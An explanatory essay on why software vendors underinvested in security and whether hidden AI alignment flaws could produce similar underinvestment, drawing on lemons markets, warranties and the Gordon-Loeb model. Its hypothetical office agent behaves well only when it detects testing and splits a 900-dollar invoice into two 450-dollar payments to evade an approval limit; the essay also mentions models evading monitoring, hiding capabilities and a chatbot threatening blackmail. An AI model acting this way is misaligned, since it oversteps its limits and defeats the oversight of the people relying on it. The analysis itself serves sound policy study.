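# Underinvestment in software security as a precedent for hidden AI alignment flaws

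## Hidden flaws in software and in AI models

Software security means keeping programs from doing things their makers meant to prevent, such as letting a stranger read someone's mail. For decades software vendors did less of this work than the damage from insecure programs seemed to justify, and from about 2000 a small group of economists and computer scientists tried to explain why. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science* by Anderson and Moore, reported the field's main finding that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, and that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the person who suffers when they fail.

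Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sell systems whose inner workings customers cannot inspect. As with software, a developer might spend too little on looking for a flaw in a model's goals if the flaw never showed. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a practitioner who has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, draws on the software record to argue that incentives inside AI companies will probably determine whether they spend enough. Whether the record supports that view depends on how similar the two kinds of flaw are, and an invented example of each makes them easier to compare.

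### A router with a flawed login

Suppose a company sells a home router whose settings page asks for a password. A programmer in a hurry wrote the check so that the router refuses any request whose password differs from the stored one. If a request has no password field at all, the router finds nothing to compare and lets it through. Owners are unlikely to discover this, because web browsers always send the field, so wrong passwords fail and the right one works. Reviewers are unlikely to find it either, because they focus on signal strength.

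The faulty check is a *vulnerability*, a defect in software that lets someone do what the system's makers meant to prevent. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, links the term to the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy" in its guidance page *Vulnerability*. The policy here was implicit, because nobody at the router company had written down that a request without a password must fail.

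Two years after release, a man who takes routers apart for profit notices the gap and writes an *exploit*, a working method of using a vulnerability. His is a short program that takes control of the router by sending a request without the field. The company does not know about the flaw, which makes it a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know of or has had no time to fix. He takes over forty thousand routers and uses them to flood an online bookshop with traffic until the owner pays him to stop. The households notice at most an evening of slow internet. The bookshop, which never bought anything from the router company, loses a week of sales.

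The firm that hosts the bookshop's website traces the traffic to one model of router. A researcher buys one, finds the missing check and tells the company, which writes a *patch*, a change to released software that removes a vulnerability. (NIST, the US standards institute, also uses the word for changes that correct ordinary malfunctions or add features.) The patch is a single line that refuses any request without a password. Each household still has to install it, and the exploit keeps working on every router whose owner hasn't. For that reason, CERT/CC lists quickly reducing the number of vulnerable copies in use as one of the goals of responding to a vulnerability.

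### An office agent that keeps its limits when tested

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the aims and follows the rules its developers intended, and *misaligned* if it pursues other aims or follows other rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with more than a hundred contributors, uses "misalignment" more broadly, for a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on the context.

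Misalignment can arise without anyone making a mistake as plain as the missing password check. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its rules line by line. The score may be a poor measure of what they want, or the model may learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. An agent that had learned to collect coins would have behaved identically during training, so no test with the coin in its usual place could have told the two apart.

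Suppose a developer sells an office agent, an AI system that reads a firm's mail, files its documents and pays its invoices without step-by-step supervision. Its instructions forbid any payment above 500 dollars unless a manager approves. Before release the developer runs thousands of trials, and the agent asks for approval every time. But the trial offices are recognizable by their made-up suppliers, oddly tidy inboxes and invoices just above the limit, and training has produced an agent that finishes its tasks but keeps to the limit only where someone may be checking. At a customer's office, it asks for approval during the day, while the manager is answering messages. One night, with a backlog to clear and nobody logged in, it reaches an invoice for 900 dollars due at midnight, pays it in two parts of 450 and records it as settled. The supplier has been paid and the accounts balance, so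 the customer sees no problem and renews the contract.

This is a *hidden alignment flaw*, misalignment that has not shown in ordinary use or testing. It stays hidden through *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behavior. Some months later, one of the split invoices turns out to be a forgery. The firm has lost money, but it blames the forger, so nobody has a reason to examine the agent.

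Even a developer that learned of the problem could not fix it the way the router company did, by changing a line of code and reading it to see that it works. The developer could penalise the behaviour in training, but according to Bengio and colleagues, such penalties can lead models to produce outputs that evade the monitoring instead of doing what the developer wanted. Researchers have caught real models lying, hiding capabilities and sabotaging tasks, though *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that many of the worst cases come from staged experiments.

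Customers can see most of the flaws they dislike in AI products. If a chatbot invents a train time, the customer misses the train, complains, and perhaps changes to another product. The developer hears about the error and has a commercial reason to reduce it. Misalignment can be just as visible. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose him or her. Its developer certainly did not intend this, and the user promptly reported it. A flaw is hidden if a customer taking ordinary care would not find it. This distinction is not sharp, since a patient may never learn that a chatbot's medical advice was wrong. But a good complaint record is weak evidence about the office agent, because its flaw produces no complaints.

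### The argument by precedent

The argument from software to AI has five steps.

1. Buyers could not see how secure a piece of software was.
2. Vendors did not bear most of the losses when attackers used a vulnerability.
3. Vendors therefore invested too little in security, until pressure from outside changed what neglect cost them.
4. Customers cannot see hidden alignment flaws either, and developers would not bear most of the losses from them.
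5. Developers will therefore probably invest too little in finding and removing hidden alignment flaws, unless similar pressure arrives.

Economists call security spending socially optimal when one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of losses, whoever bears them. Underinvestment is spending less than that. Suppose a review costing 20,000 dollars would have caught the router flaw, and that without it the expected losses come to 500,000 dollars, of which the company bears only 5,000, in support calls and returned routers. The review would prevent far more in losses than it costs, but a company that counts only its own money will skip it because it would save less than it spends. The existence of flaws does not prove underinvestment, since some would remain even at the optimum.

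Anderson and Moore argue that buyers have no reason to trust vendors' claims about software security, and so no reason to pay more for it, while vendors have shifted most of the risks of software onto other people. Customers reward new features and early release. Under those conditions, Anderson and Moore call shipping a product now and repairing it by the third version "perfectly rational behavior".

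The argument depends most on the inference from these conditions to low spending, but software could also be insecure because secure software is hard to write. Anderson and Moore think that vendors could easily have prevented many of the flaws. *Security Mindset* partly agrees. It reports that leadership support, meaning incentives, was the most reliable predictor of how many security defects an organisation produced, and describes an employer that threatened to dismiss any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. This evidence is one person's recollection, without figures. The essay also holds that after decades of experience the industry still cannot produce secure software, and that hardly any program of real size would survive a year in which anyone could earn a million dollars by breaking it. Difficulty matters even more in AI, where, as Bengio and colleagues write,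 researchers cannot yet reliably train systems to behave as intended. A developer could spend generously and still release the office agent. The argument by precedent is a prediction about spending, and it leaves open how much more spending would help.

Bengio and colleagues list several conditions in AI development that resemble the old software market. Developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems in training and results on internal tests. Many harms fall on third parties. How existing liability law applies is unclear, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. They hedge these points, and they are writing about AI risks in general. With a hidden alignment flaw, the developer may be as unaware of it as the customer. The argument still holds because the developer knows how hard it looked, and a customer who cannot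 tell a thorough search from a token one will not pay extra for the thorough one. Anderson and Moore point out that software vendors, too, often did not know how secure their own products were.

One can reach the same conclusion without a precedent. The talk *How to develop AI competitively without falling victim to collective action problems* lists market incentives, liability law and regulation as the standard reasons firms make safe products. Where an *information asymmetry* (one party to a deal knows something relevant to its value that the other does not) weakens them, competition could push spending on safety below the social optimum. This seems to have happened in the software market.

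### The rival reading

The same history also supports a more reassuring account, which likewise has five steps.

1. Attacks exposed the flaws. Attackers wanted money or disruption, both left traces, and the traces led back to the defective product.
2. Customers who could now see the problem punished vendors, through lost sales and bad publicity.
3. Vendors responded by spending more on security, and software became more secure.
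4. A hidden alignment flaw serious enough to matter will sooner or later do something that people notice, and AI developers depend on their customers' trust as much as software vendors did.
5. Developers will therefore correct their early neglect, and nobody needs to design special remedies to make them.

On this reading, the router story is a success. No one used the flaw for two years, it came to light soon after someone did serious harm with it, and one line of code removed it from new routers. A company known for hijacked routers would also have trouble selling its next model.

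Anderson and Moore cite two studies that suggest exposing software flaws leads to their repair. Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure of vulnerabilities made vendors issue fixes faster and that, although attacks increased, the number of reported vulnerabilities declined over time. Ozment and Schechter found that the rate at which people disclosed new vulnerabilities in the unchanged core of FreeBSD, a free operating system, fell over six years. Neither study shows that customers punish vendors for flaws. FreeBSD has no paying customers to lose, and publication by researchers is pressure from outside the market, which the argument by precedent already allows for.

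Evidence on punishment itself is thinner. Studies in the same review found that companies' share prices tended to fall after they reported a breach that leaked confidential information, and that share prices fell after privacy breaches but eventually recovered. *Security Mindset* gives the example of TJX, a retailer that paid millions of dollars in fines after one of the largest data breaches in history, and whose share price soon recovered. In all these cases, investors were reacting to the company that lost the data, which may not have written the faulty software.

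In both readings, software vendors neglected security and changed course once flaws came to light. The readings differ on whether customers or outside pressure caused the change, and so on whether anyone needs to arrange a similar correction for AI in advance. Both also assume that flaws come to light. If hidden alignment flaws are exposed about as readily as software vulnerabilities were, the software record suggests some bad years followed by improvement. If most stay hidden, customers will not know to punish developers for them, and legislators, large buyers and researchers will not know to press for fixes.

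### What a remedy has to observe

Every remedy for neglect has a *trigger*, an observable event or test result that must occur before the remedy takes effect. A law that makes companies tell people about stolen data has no effect until somebody discovers the theft. A lawsuit needs an injured party who can trace the injury to a defect. In the router case, both triggers can occur, because the bookshop knows it is under attack and the hosting firm can trace the traffic. In the office agent case, the customer believes that a forger took the money, so neither trigger occurs.

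Other remedies apply before any harm occurs. A government that buys software can demand test results or an *attestation*, a vendor's signed statement that it followed stated practices, and companies can pledge to carry out certain checks on every product. These measures can still miss hidden flaws, although they seem well suited to them because they take effect whether or not a flaw has done any damage. The office agent passed thousands of tests, and its developer could truthfully sign a statement that it had run them. Each remedy's usefulness against hidden alignment flaws therefore depends on what someone must observe before it takes effect, and on whether such a flaw would ever produce that evidence.

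## Why buyers could not pay for security they could not see

Buyers could not see how secure software was. Some would presumably have paid more for secure software, and some vendors could have written it, so it is not obvious why these sales did not happen. The usual explanation comes from the market for used cars.

### Why the good cars stay at home

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how, when buyers cannot tell lemons from good cars, only lemons may be left for sale. When Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the literature in its field.

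Anderson and Moore explain the model with a town that has 50 good used cars for sale, worth 2,000 dollars each, and 50 lemons, worth 1,000 dollars each. Sellers know which cars are which, but buyers do not. A car picked at random is worth 1,500 dollars on average, but nobody with a good car will sell it at that price, while the owners of lemons gladly will. Once buyers work out that every car on sale for 1,500 dollars is a lemon, they stop paying more than 1,000. A price of 2,000 dollars would bring back the good cars, but the lemons would still be on sale, so buyers would be paying 2,000 dollars for a car worth 1,500 on average.

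Nobody loses much in this version, because a good car is worth as much to its owner as to a buyer. The harm arises when the buyer values it more. Suppose a good car is worth 2,000 dollars to a buyer and its owner would accept 1,800. A sale would make them 200 dollars better off together, but it does not happen because a buyer who might be getting a lemon will not pay more than 1,500.

In general, good sellers leave when the lowest price they would accept is higher than the average value to buyers of everything on offer, so hidden quality does not ruin every market. If a fraction *q* of the cars are good, the average value is 2,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which reaches 1,800 only when *q* is at least 0.8. The good cars would therefore sell in a town where four cars in five were good, or in the original town if their owners were short of money and would take 1,400.

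With more than two grades of car, the market can fail in stages. Suppose equal numbers of cars are worth 1,000, 1,400, 1,800 and 2,200 dollars to buyers, and each owner would accept 100 dollars less than that. Buyers who cannot tell the grades apart will pay at most the average, 1,600 dollars, so the owners of the two best grades withdraw. The average then falls to 1,200 dollars, so the owners of the 1,400-dollar cars, who want 1,300, withdraw too. Only the worst cars sell, although each lost sale would have benefited both buyer and seller. Economists call this a *lemons market*, where buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so good products earn no premium and their sellers withdraw them.

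### From cars to software

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used the lemons model to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones, even where vendors compete. In his example, 100 good used cars worth 3,000 dollars each and 100 lemons worth 1,000 each are for sale, and buyers cannot tell them apart. The price starts at 2,000 dollars, but owners of good cars will not sell for that, so it falls to 1,000. Five years later, Anderson and Moore applied the same reasoning to software generally.

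The owner of a used car can't choose its quality, only whether to sell it, but a software vendor decides how good to make its product. When buyers refuse to pay for quality, the vendor can stay in the market and do less security work. The company sold at least forty thousand routers, so the 20,000-dollar review that would have caught the flaw would have cost at most fifty cents a router. Many households might have paid that. But a reviewed router and an unreviewed one look the same in the shop, and a rival can print "secure" on the box without paying for a review. In a later survey, *Internet Security*, Moore and Anderson (2012) say that vendors in this position invest in marketing rather than engineering.

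Anderson also pointed out that better information would not always be enough. Managers often buy products they know to be mediocre or even defective from well-known suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get them fired when something goes wrong. These managers would ignore a security rating even if it were accurate.

### A test that misses some lemons

An obvious remedy is to test the product before buying it. Return to the town with 50 good cars and 50 lemons, where owners of good cars want at least 1,800 dollars, and let a mechanic inspect every car. He always passes a good car, and he catches a lemon with probability *d*. Of the 50 lemons, he passes 50(1 − *d*). If all the owners bring their cars, the chance that a car with a pass is good is

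0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *d*)), which simplifies to 1 / (2 − *d*).

For such a car, a buyer will pay 1,000 dollars plus 1,000 times that chance. The price reaches 1,800 only if the chance is at least 0.8, which requires *d* to be at least 0.75.

| Share of lemons the mechanic catches | Chance that a car with a pass is good | Most a buyer would pay | Do owners of good cars sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $1,500 | No |
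| 50% | 67% | $1,667 | No |
| 70% | 77% | $1,769 | No |
| 75% | 80% | $1,800 | Yes |
| 90% | 91% | $1,909 | Yes |

The middle columns are calculated as if the good cars were for sale, but in the first three rows they are not. If the mechanic catches half the lemons, a buyer would pay 1,667 dollars for a car with a pass, which is too little for the owners of good cars, so they do not sell. Every car with a pass is then a lemon the mechanic missed. Raising the share of lemons he catches from 0 to 70 percent brings back no good cars, but raising it to 75 percent brings back all of them. The share he has to catch depends on how many of the town's cars are lemons, and if four in five were, he would have to catch about 94 percent of them.

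If half of all insecure products pass a security test, a careful vendor whose product passes cannot charge enough to cover the extra engineering, because buyers know how many careless vendors' products pass too. The vendor may then stop doing the extra engineering while still holding the pass.

For alignment tests, *d* is the chance that a developer's trials expose a hidden flaw in a model that has one. Running more trials raises *d* only if each trial has some chance of exposing the flaw. If a flaw appeared at random in one trial in a hundred, 300 trials would expose it about 95 percent of the time. But the office agent recognises the trials, so *d* stays close to zero even if its developer runs thousands.

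The mechanic's customers also know how often he is wrong, but nobody knows this about an alignment test, because a flaw that the test misses and that never shows up afterwards goes unrecorded. Customers might then mistake a weak test for a strong one. The price would hold up and careful developers would stay in the market, but a careless developer whose model passed would get the same price, so developers would still gain nothing by being careful.

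### Sellers who do not know either

Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling. Ian Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that sellers of security usually do not, and that it is a mistake to infer from the buyer's ignorance that the seller is informed. His example is a burglar alarm. The maker can check that it sets and beeps, but not that it reduces burglaries. A hired burglar might be incompetent or dishonest, and a real one looks for whatever gap the test left out. Grigg calls the result a market for silver bullets, meaning products that people present as effective without any rational means of backing up the claim. His essay sorts markets by who is informed:

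| | Buyer knows | Buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Ordinary goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller does not know** | Insurance, where customers know their own risks | Silver bullets (security) |

Anderson and Moore grant part of this in their remark about vendors' own ignorance. Grigg calls his own evidence about sellers anecdotal and concedes in a note that the distinction may not hold up. A follow-up post on his blog, Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), cites a survey by the research firm Forrester, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies surveyed rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. That is good evidence that buyers don't know how well their security works. The post acknowledges that the survey is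 not evidence of what vendors know, and proposes comparing suppliers' claims with incident rates to find out.

If Grigg is right, the market fails differently. Suppose the car owners in the town have never driven their cars and know no more about them than the buyers do. An owner who would take 1,800 dollars for a good car and 900 for a lemon would take about 1,350 for a car that might be either. All hundred cars then sell at 1,500. But no seller has a reason to offer a better car, because neither side would recognise it.

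The usual remedy for a lemons market also fails when sellers don't know how secure their own software is. The owner of a good car knows it is good and has a reason to pay to prove it. Akerlof, as Grigg recounts, expected guarantees, brand names, licensing and certification to develop for this purpose. A software seller without that knowledge has nothing to signal, and forcing it to disclose what it knows accomplishes little because somebody has to produce the information first.

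Grigg thinks companies imitate each other because they lack information about security. A company that suffers a breach pays for the breach and for the bad publicity, which rivals make worse by pointing out that they use different products. If the publicity costs more than the breach, the safest purchase is whatever everyone else has bought. These common purchases become "best practice", and a company that departs from them takes a risk even when it is replacing a poor product. Breaches are too rare to prove these choices wrong. AI developers could settle on a common set of alignment tests by copying each other in the same way, and a hidden flaw would give them no reason to revise those tests.

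Uncertainty about attacks can lower a firm's security spending even if the firm would bear all the losses itself. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Böhme and Moore in which a firm faces several possible attacks and is unsure which would be cheapest for the attacker. The firm may rationally protect little at first, wait for an attack, and repair whatever broke. Moore and Anderson conclude that this uncertainty can explain underinvestment just as well as losses to third parties can. Waiting makes sense in the model because the firm learns from attacks where it is weak. The developer of the office agent would learn nothing by waiting, because its customer blames a forger.

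Grigg's objection does not remove all of the information asymmetry, because a vendor knows how hard it looked for flaws and its customers do not. Buyers therefore face a lemons market in effort, in which they will not pay extra for a search they cannot verify. A developer that could prove its effort could charge for it, if buyers had reason to think such effort finds flaws.

### What the buyer learns afterwards

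Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a *search good* before purchase, for example by counting the sockets on the back of a router. They can judge an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They cannot judge a *credence good* even after using it. For example, a driver whose garage replaced a part may never know whether the old one was worn out.

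Used cars are experience goods. Akerlof, in a passage Grigg quotes, says that an owner forms a good idea of a car's quality after having it for some time. Financial Cryptography contrasts this with security, remarking that the buyer of a lemon is "regrettably over-informed afterwards" while a company's head of security never learns the quality of what the company bought.

Buyers discover visible bugs, such as crashes or a chatbot's invented train times, by using the software, which makes it an experience good. Vulnerabilities are credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even after use, because a router with a faulty password check carries traffic as well as one with a working check. An attack can reveal the flaw, though often to someone other than the owner, as with the bookshop.

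A hidden alignment flaw is also a credence quality. Reputation pushes sellers of experience goods to maintain quality because buyers eventually find out whether they got what they paid for, but the office agent's customer never finds out.

### Warranties as a signal

If buyers cannot judge a product, a seller can offer to pay when it fails. Suppose a warranty pays $100,000 after a break-in, and each year 1 percent of a good vendor's customers and 5 percent of a bad vendor's customers file a claim. The warranty costs the good vendor an average of $1,000 per customer each year and the bad vendor $5,000. If customers will pay an extra $3,000 a year for a product with a warranty, only the good vendor gains by offering one, so customers can infer from the offer that the product is more secure.

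Some security companies have offered "cyber warranties", which promise customers money if they are hacked. Woods (2023) studied fourteen of them in *Lemons and Liability*. WhiteHat Security, which audits clients' systems, announced the first in 2014, promising customers who were hacked a refund of their fees and up to 250,000 dollars towards the costs of the breach. It doubled the limit the next year. Other vendors followed with limits from 50,000 to 5 million dollars, though many set conditions that lowered the effective limit, such as a cap of 1,000 dollars per machine.

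The warranties have considerable exclusions. One auditing company covered only losses from vulnerabilities that were already public when it did the audit, which excludes every zero-day. A backup company covered ransoms for unlocking a customer's files but not ransoms for keeping stolen files private, a kind of extortion that backups cannot prevent. Some warranties also require the customer to install and maintain the product as specified. Woods gives no figures for what vendors paid out, so it is hard to say how much risk they accepted.

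To see whether warranties indicate quality, Woods collected about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with a warranty averaged 4.81 stars out of five, against 4.46 for the others. The difference is statistically significant and consistent with warranties indicating quality, but it is weak evidence about security. Customers could not easily judge what they were rating, as Woods admits, and they may have been rewarding good customer service. He calls security products credence goods, but he defines these as goods whose effectiveness buyers cannot observe until after purchase, and that definition fits experience goods better. If buyers did learn how effective a product was after purchase, both the ratings and the warranties would be more informative.

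Warranties have spread slowly. Even in the market for protecting individual computers, where they are most common, products with a warranty account for only 22.8 percent of ratings. Woods, who works for the insurer Coalition and the University of Edinburgh, found no security warranties on software other than security products. He also notes that investigators often cannot name a single cause for a breach, which makes it hard to decide which vendor's warranty should cover it.

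This last problem would be worse for alignment. A warranty distinguishes good vendors from bad ones only if the bad ones pay out more often, which requires customers to notice failures and trace them to the product. If customers noticed one failure in five, the warranty in the example would cost the bad vendor 1,000 dollars per customer, so it would also offer one to earn the extra 3,000. If they noticed none, the warranty would cost nothing, and the developer of the office agent could offer 5 million dollars against misalignment without ever receiving a claim.

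### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested how people choose among AI systems of hidden quality. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, the lemons, 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the participant's group. The researchers replaced the pool after every decision so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Each correct answer earned 30 coins.

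The groups also saw different information. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for two-thirds of the lemons and high for the rest and for every good system. The score therefore worked like a mechanic who catches 67 percent of lemons. In the town of used cars, this would have raised the price to 1,750 dollars, slightly less than the owners of good cars want. A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons but saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of each system's training data, and the two scores together identified every lemon.

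Participants who saw only names learned little over the 30 rounds. They used the AI systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Showing the accuracy score did not change how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. With three lemons in the pool, they earned 36 more coins per ten decisions, worth slightly more than one extra correct answer. With six lemons, they earned 24 more. With nine, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Only one in four high-scoring systems in that pool was good, so following the score helped little.

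Full information brought a much larger gain of 91 coins over names alone when the pool contained nine lemons. Participants still delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, though they could always identify a system that was right nine times in ten. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Buyers may fail to reward quality even when they can see it.

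The experiment supports the buyers' half of the lemons model, since people did use an imperfect label to avoid bad systems. It does not test the sellers' half. In Erlei and colleagues' theoretical model, prices fall as lemons multiply until good sellers leave, but their experiment fixed the price and the pool of systems, so no seller of a good system could withdraw and no developer could decide to spend less.

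The experiment applies even more narrowly to alignment. Erlei and colleagues say their measure of quality excludes alignment with human values, and they expect that people might underestimate the risks even under full disclosure if lemons were unsafe systems instead of inaccurate ones. Participants also learned after every decision whether the answer had been right, which made each AI system an experience good, one whose quality buyers can judge after using it. Outside the laboratory even accuracy can be harder to check, and Erlei and colleagues cite work by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which people struggled to judge an algorithm's predictions both before and after using them. Everyone in the experiment who saw the score also knew that one lemon in three would have a high score. A firm choosing an office agent can ask how many trials it passed, but nobody can tell the firm what share of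 flawed agents would have passed the same trials.

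## Why vendors did not bear the cost of insecure software

Even buyers who knew exactly how secure a program was would have paid only for the security that protected them. If the router's box had carried an accurate security label, few households would have paid more for a safer router, because the risk fell almost entirely on the bookshop. Economists call the bookshop's loss an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction.

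### Protection that benefits someone else

In 2000 the economist Hal Varian used this idea to explain why people spent so little on antivirus software. As Anderson and Moore recount, a typical virus of the time used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. A rational person might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but not to stop an attack on somebody else.

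Suppose 10,000 infected computers together do $500,000 of damage to one company. Protecting them all would cost $200,000, so it would be worth doing. But each owner would spend $20 and save nothing. The company could pay the owners to protect their machines, but it would have to find 10,000 strangers and make a deal with each.

The same problem arises when organisations buy software on behalf of others. Anderson and Moore cite medical records systems, which hospital directors and insurers choose with accounts and costs in mind, while patients suffer if the records leak. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers (2018) concluded in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that externalities from cyberattacks may rationally lead private firms to invest less in security than is socially optimal.

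Security also depends on how people's efforts combine. Anderson and Moore compare a computer system to a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family's stretch, but in a war of attrition everybody's efforts add up. Writing a program can resemble guarding the wall, because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing it is more like the war of attrition. In a model by Varian, when efforts add up, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others rely on it.

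In the United States, a bank whose customer disputed a card transaction had to show that the customer was cheating or give a refund. British banks generally got away with claiming that their cash machines were secure, so a customer who complained must be mistaken or lying. Although they bore less of the loss, British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. British bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and they became careless.

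The two countries' banks presumably differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It still complicates the argument by precedent, which predicts low spending where others bear the losses. An AI developer in the position of the British banks might spend heavily but badly on safety. The American rule also relied on customers noticing withdrawals they had not made, whereas the office agent's customer sees nothing to dispute.

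### Why it paid to release early

A vendor that delays a product for a security review loses sales. In much of the software industry it could lose far more because of *network effects*, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose two companies write operating systems. One releases its system in January with security flaws, while the other spends six months removing the flaws from its own. By July, other companies have written programs for the first system, and new buyers choose it for those programs. The careful company may never catch up, even if its product is better.

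Anderson and Moore add that a company building such a platform has to please the makers of complementary products as well as its own customers. Security can make those makers' work harder, for example by restricting what their programs may do. Platform vendors therefore commonly ignored security while building their market position. Once they had captured the market, they added more security than customers needed, to lock the customers in. This is the reasoning behind the policy of "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

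Patches made the policy cheaper. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, model a firm that weighs releasing a buggy product early against investing in repairs later. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for a million, and extra copies cost almost nothing, whereas a maker of physical goods has to repair each unit. The larger the market, the more a software vendor gains by releasing early with more bugs and fixing them later. At comparable costs, the software monopolist in the model releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, and invests more in support later.

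In the model, a monopolist releases its software later than is socially optimal, and with fewer bugs. A likely reason is that customers gain from using a program sooner, and the monopolist cannot charge them for all of that gain. An earlier version of the paper, by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), also models two competing firms. The firm whose product is worth more to customers enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Its customers are still better off, because they can use the product sooner and get better support.

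So a buggy first version can be a good bargain for customers, but this reasoning leaves out harm to outsiders such as the bookshop, and it depends on the vendor fixing the bugs later. In a separate model of vulnerabilities, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) found that vendors typically release patches more slowly than is socially optimal. Getting it right by version 3 also requires somebody to learn what was wrong with versions 1 and 2, and the developer of the office agent would never learn what was wrong with its agent.

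### How much security a firm will buy

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of how much a firm should spend on protecting its information, which became a standard tool in the economics of security. Suppose that without further spending an attack succeeds with probability *v*, and that a success costs the firm *L* dollars. The expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars on security, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before, because firms fix the easy problems first. One formula with this property is

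*S*(*z*, *v*) = *v* / (*az* + 1)^*b*,

where *a* and *b* describe how effective the spending is. The firm chooses *z* to make its total cost, *S*(*z*, *v*) × *L* + *z*, as small as possible. It keeps spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. If *b* = 1, this happens when *avL* / (*az* + 1)² = 1, which gives

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*.

If *avL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the firm spends nothing.

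For a vendor with *v* = 0.5, *a* = 0.00001 per dollar and *b* = 1, the first 100,000 dollars of spending halve the probability of a successful attack, and the next 100,000 bring it down to a third of its original value. If a successful attack costs the vendor 10 million dollars, *avL* is 50, and the vendor spends about 607,000 dollars, which lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 7 percent. The vendor stops there because each further dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

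The model's best-known result is that optimal spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. According to *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), Gordon and Loeb showed this for two families of formulas, the first of which includes the one above. Within that family the ceiling is (*b* / (*b* + 1))^(*b* + 1), which is 25 percent when *b* = 1 and approaches 37 percent as *b* grows. The vendor in the example spends about 12 percent of its 5 million dollar expected loss.

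The Gordon-Loeb ceiling depends on the assumption that attackers do not react to the firm's decisions. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a rational attacker also chooses how much to invest, and a defender may then find it worthwhile to spend as much as the whole potential loss. That model implies the Gordon-Loeb figures are too low for a wide range of systems.

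The firm in Gordon and Loeb's model also counts only its own losses. *SECAdvisor* (2023), which describes a planning tool built on the model, lists the missing externalities among its limits, along with the difficulty of estimating its parameters for real firms. Suppose the attack in the example also costs other people 40 million dollars, bringing the total loss to 50 million. Then *avL* is 250, and the spending that minimises the total cost to everyone is about 1.48 million dollars. The vendor spends 41 percent of that, which saves it 874,000 dollars but raises expected losses, most of them other people's, by about 1.95 million dollars.

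The dollar amount of the 37 percent ceiling therefore depends on whose losses are counted. If other people stood to lose 90 million dollars instead of 40 million, the socially optimal spending would be 2.14 million dollars. Since 37 percent of the vendor's own expected loss is only 1.84 million, the vendor could spend up to that ceiling and still spend too little.

### Failures that nobody traces

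So far we have assumed that the vendor pays 10 million dollars after every successful attack. In practice it pays only if somebody traces the failure to its product. If that happens one time in ten, the vendor expects to pay 1 million dollars per successful attack, and the formula gives security spending of about 124,000 dollars. If it happens one time in fifty, the expected payment is 200,000 dollars, which makes *avL* exactly 1, and the vendor spends nothing on security.

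The table assumes that each successful attack does 50 million dollars of damage in total, whoever ends up paying for it.

| Losses that guide the spending | Spending | Chance of a successful attack | Expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, including other people's | $1,481,000 | 3.2% | $1.6m |
| Vendor's own, every failure traced | $607,000 | 7.1% | $3.5m |
| Vendor's own, one failure in two traced | $400,000 | 10% | $5.0m |
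| Vendor's own, one failure in ten traced | $124,000 | 22% | $11.2m |
| Vendor's own, one failure in fifty traced | $0 | 50% | $25.0m |

In this example, poor tracing reduces spending more than the externality does. Ignoring other people's losses cuts spending by a little more than half, and failing to trace nine in ten failures cuts the rest by four-fifths. As tracing worsens, spending reaches zero while some failures still come to light. A company could pay for an occasional scandal and still have no financial reason to look for the next flaw.

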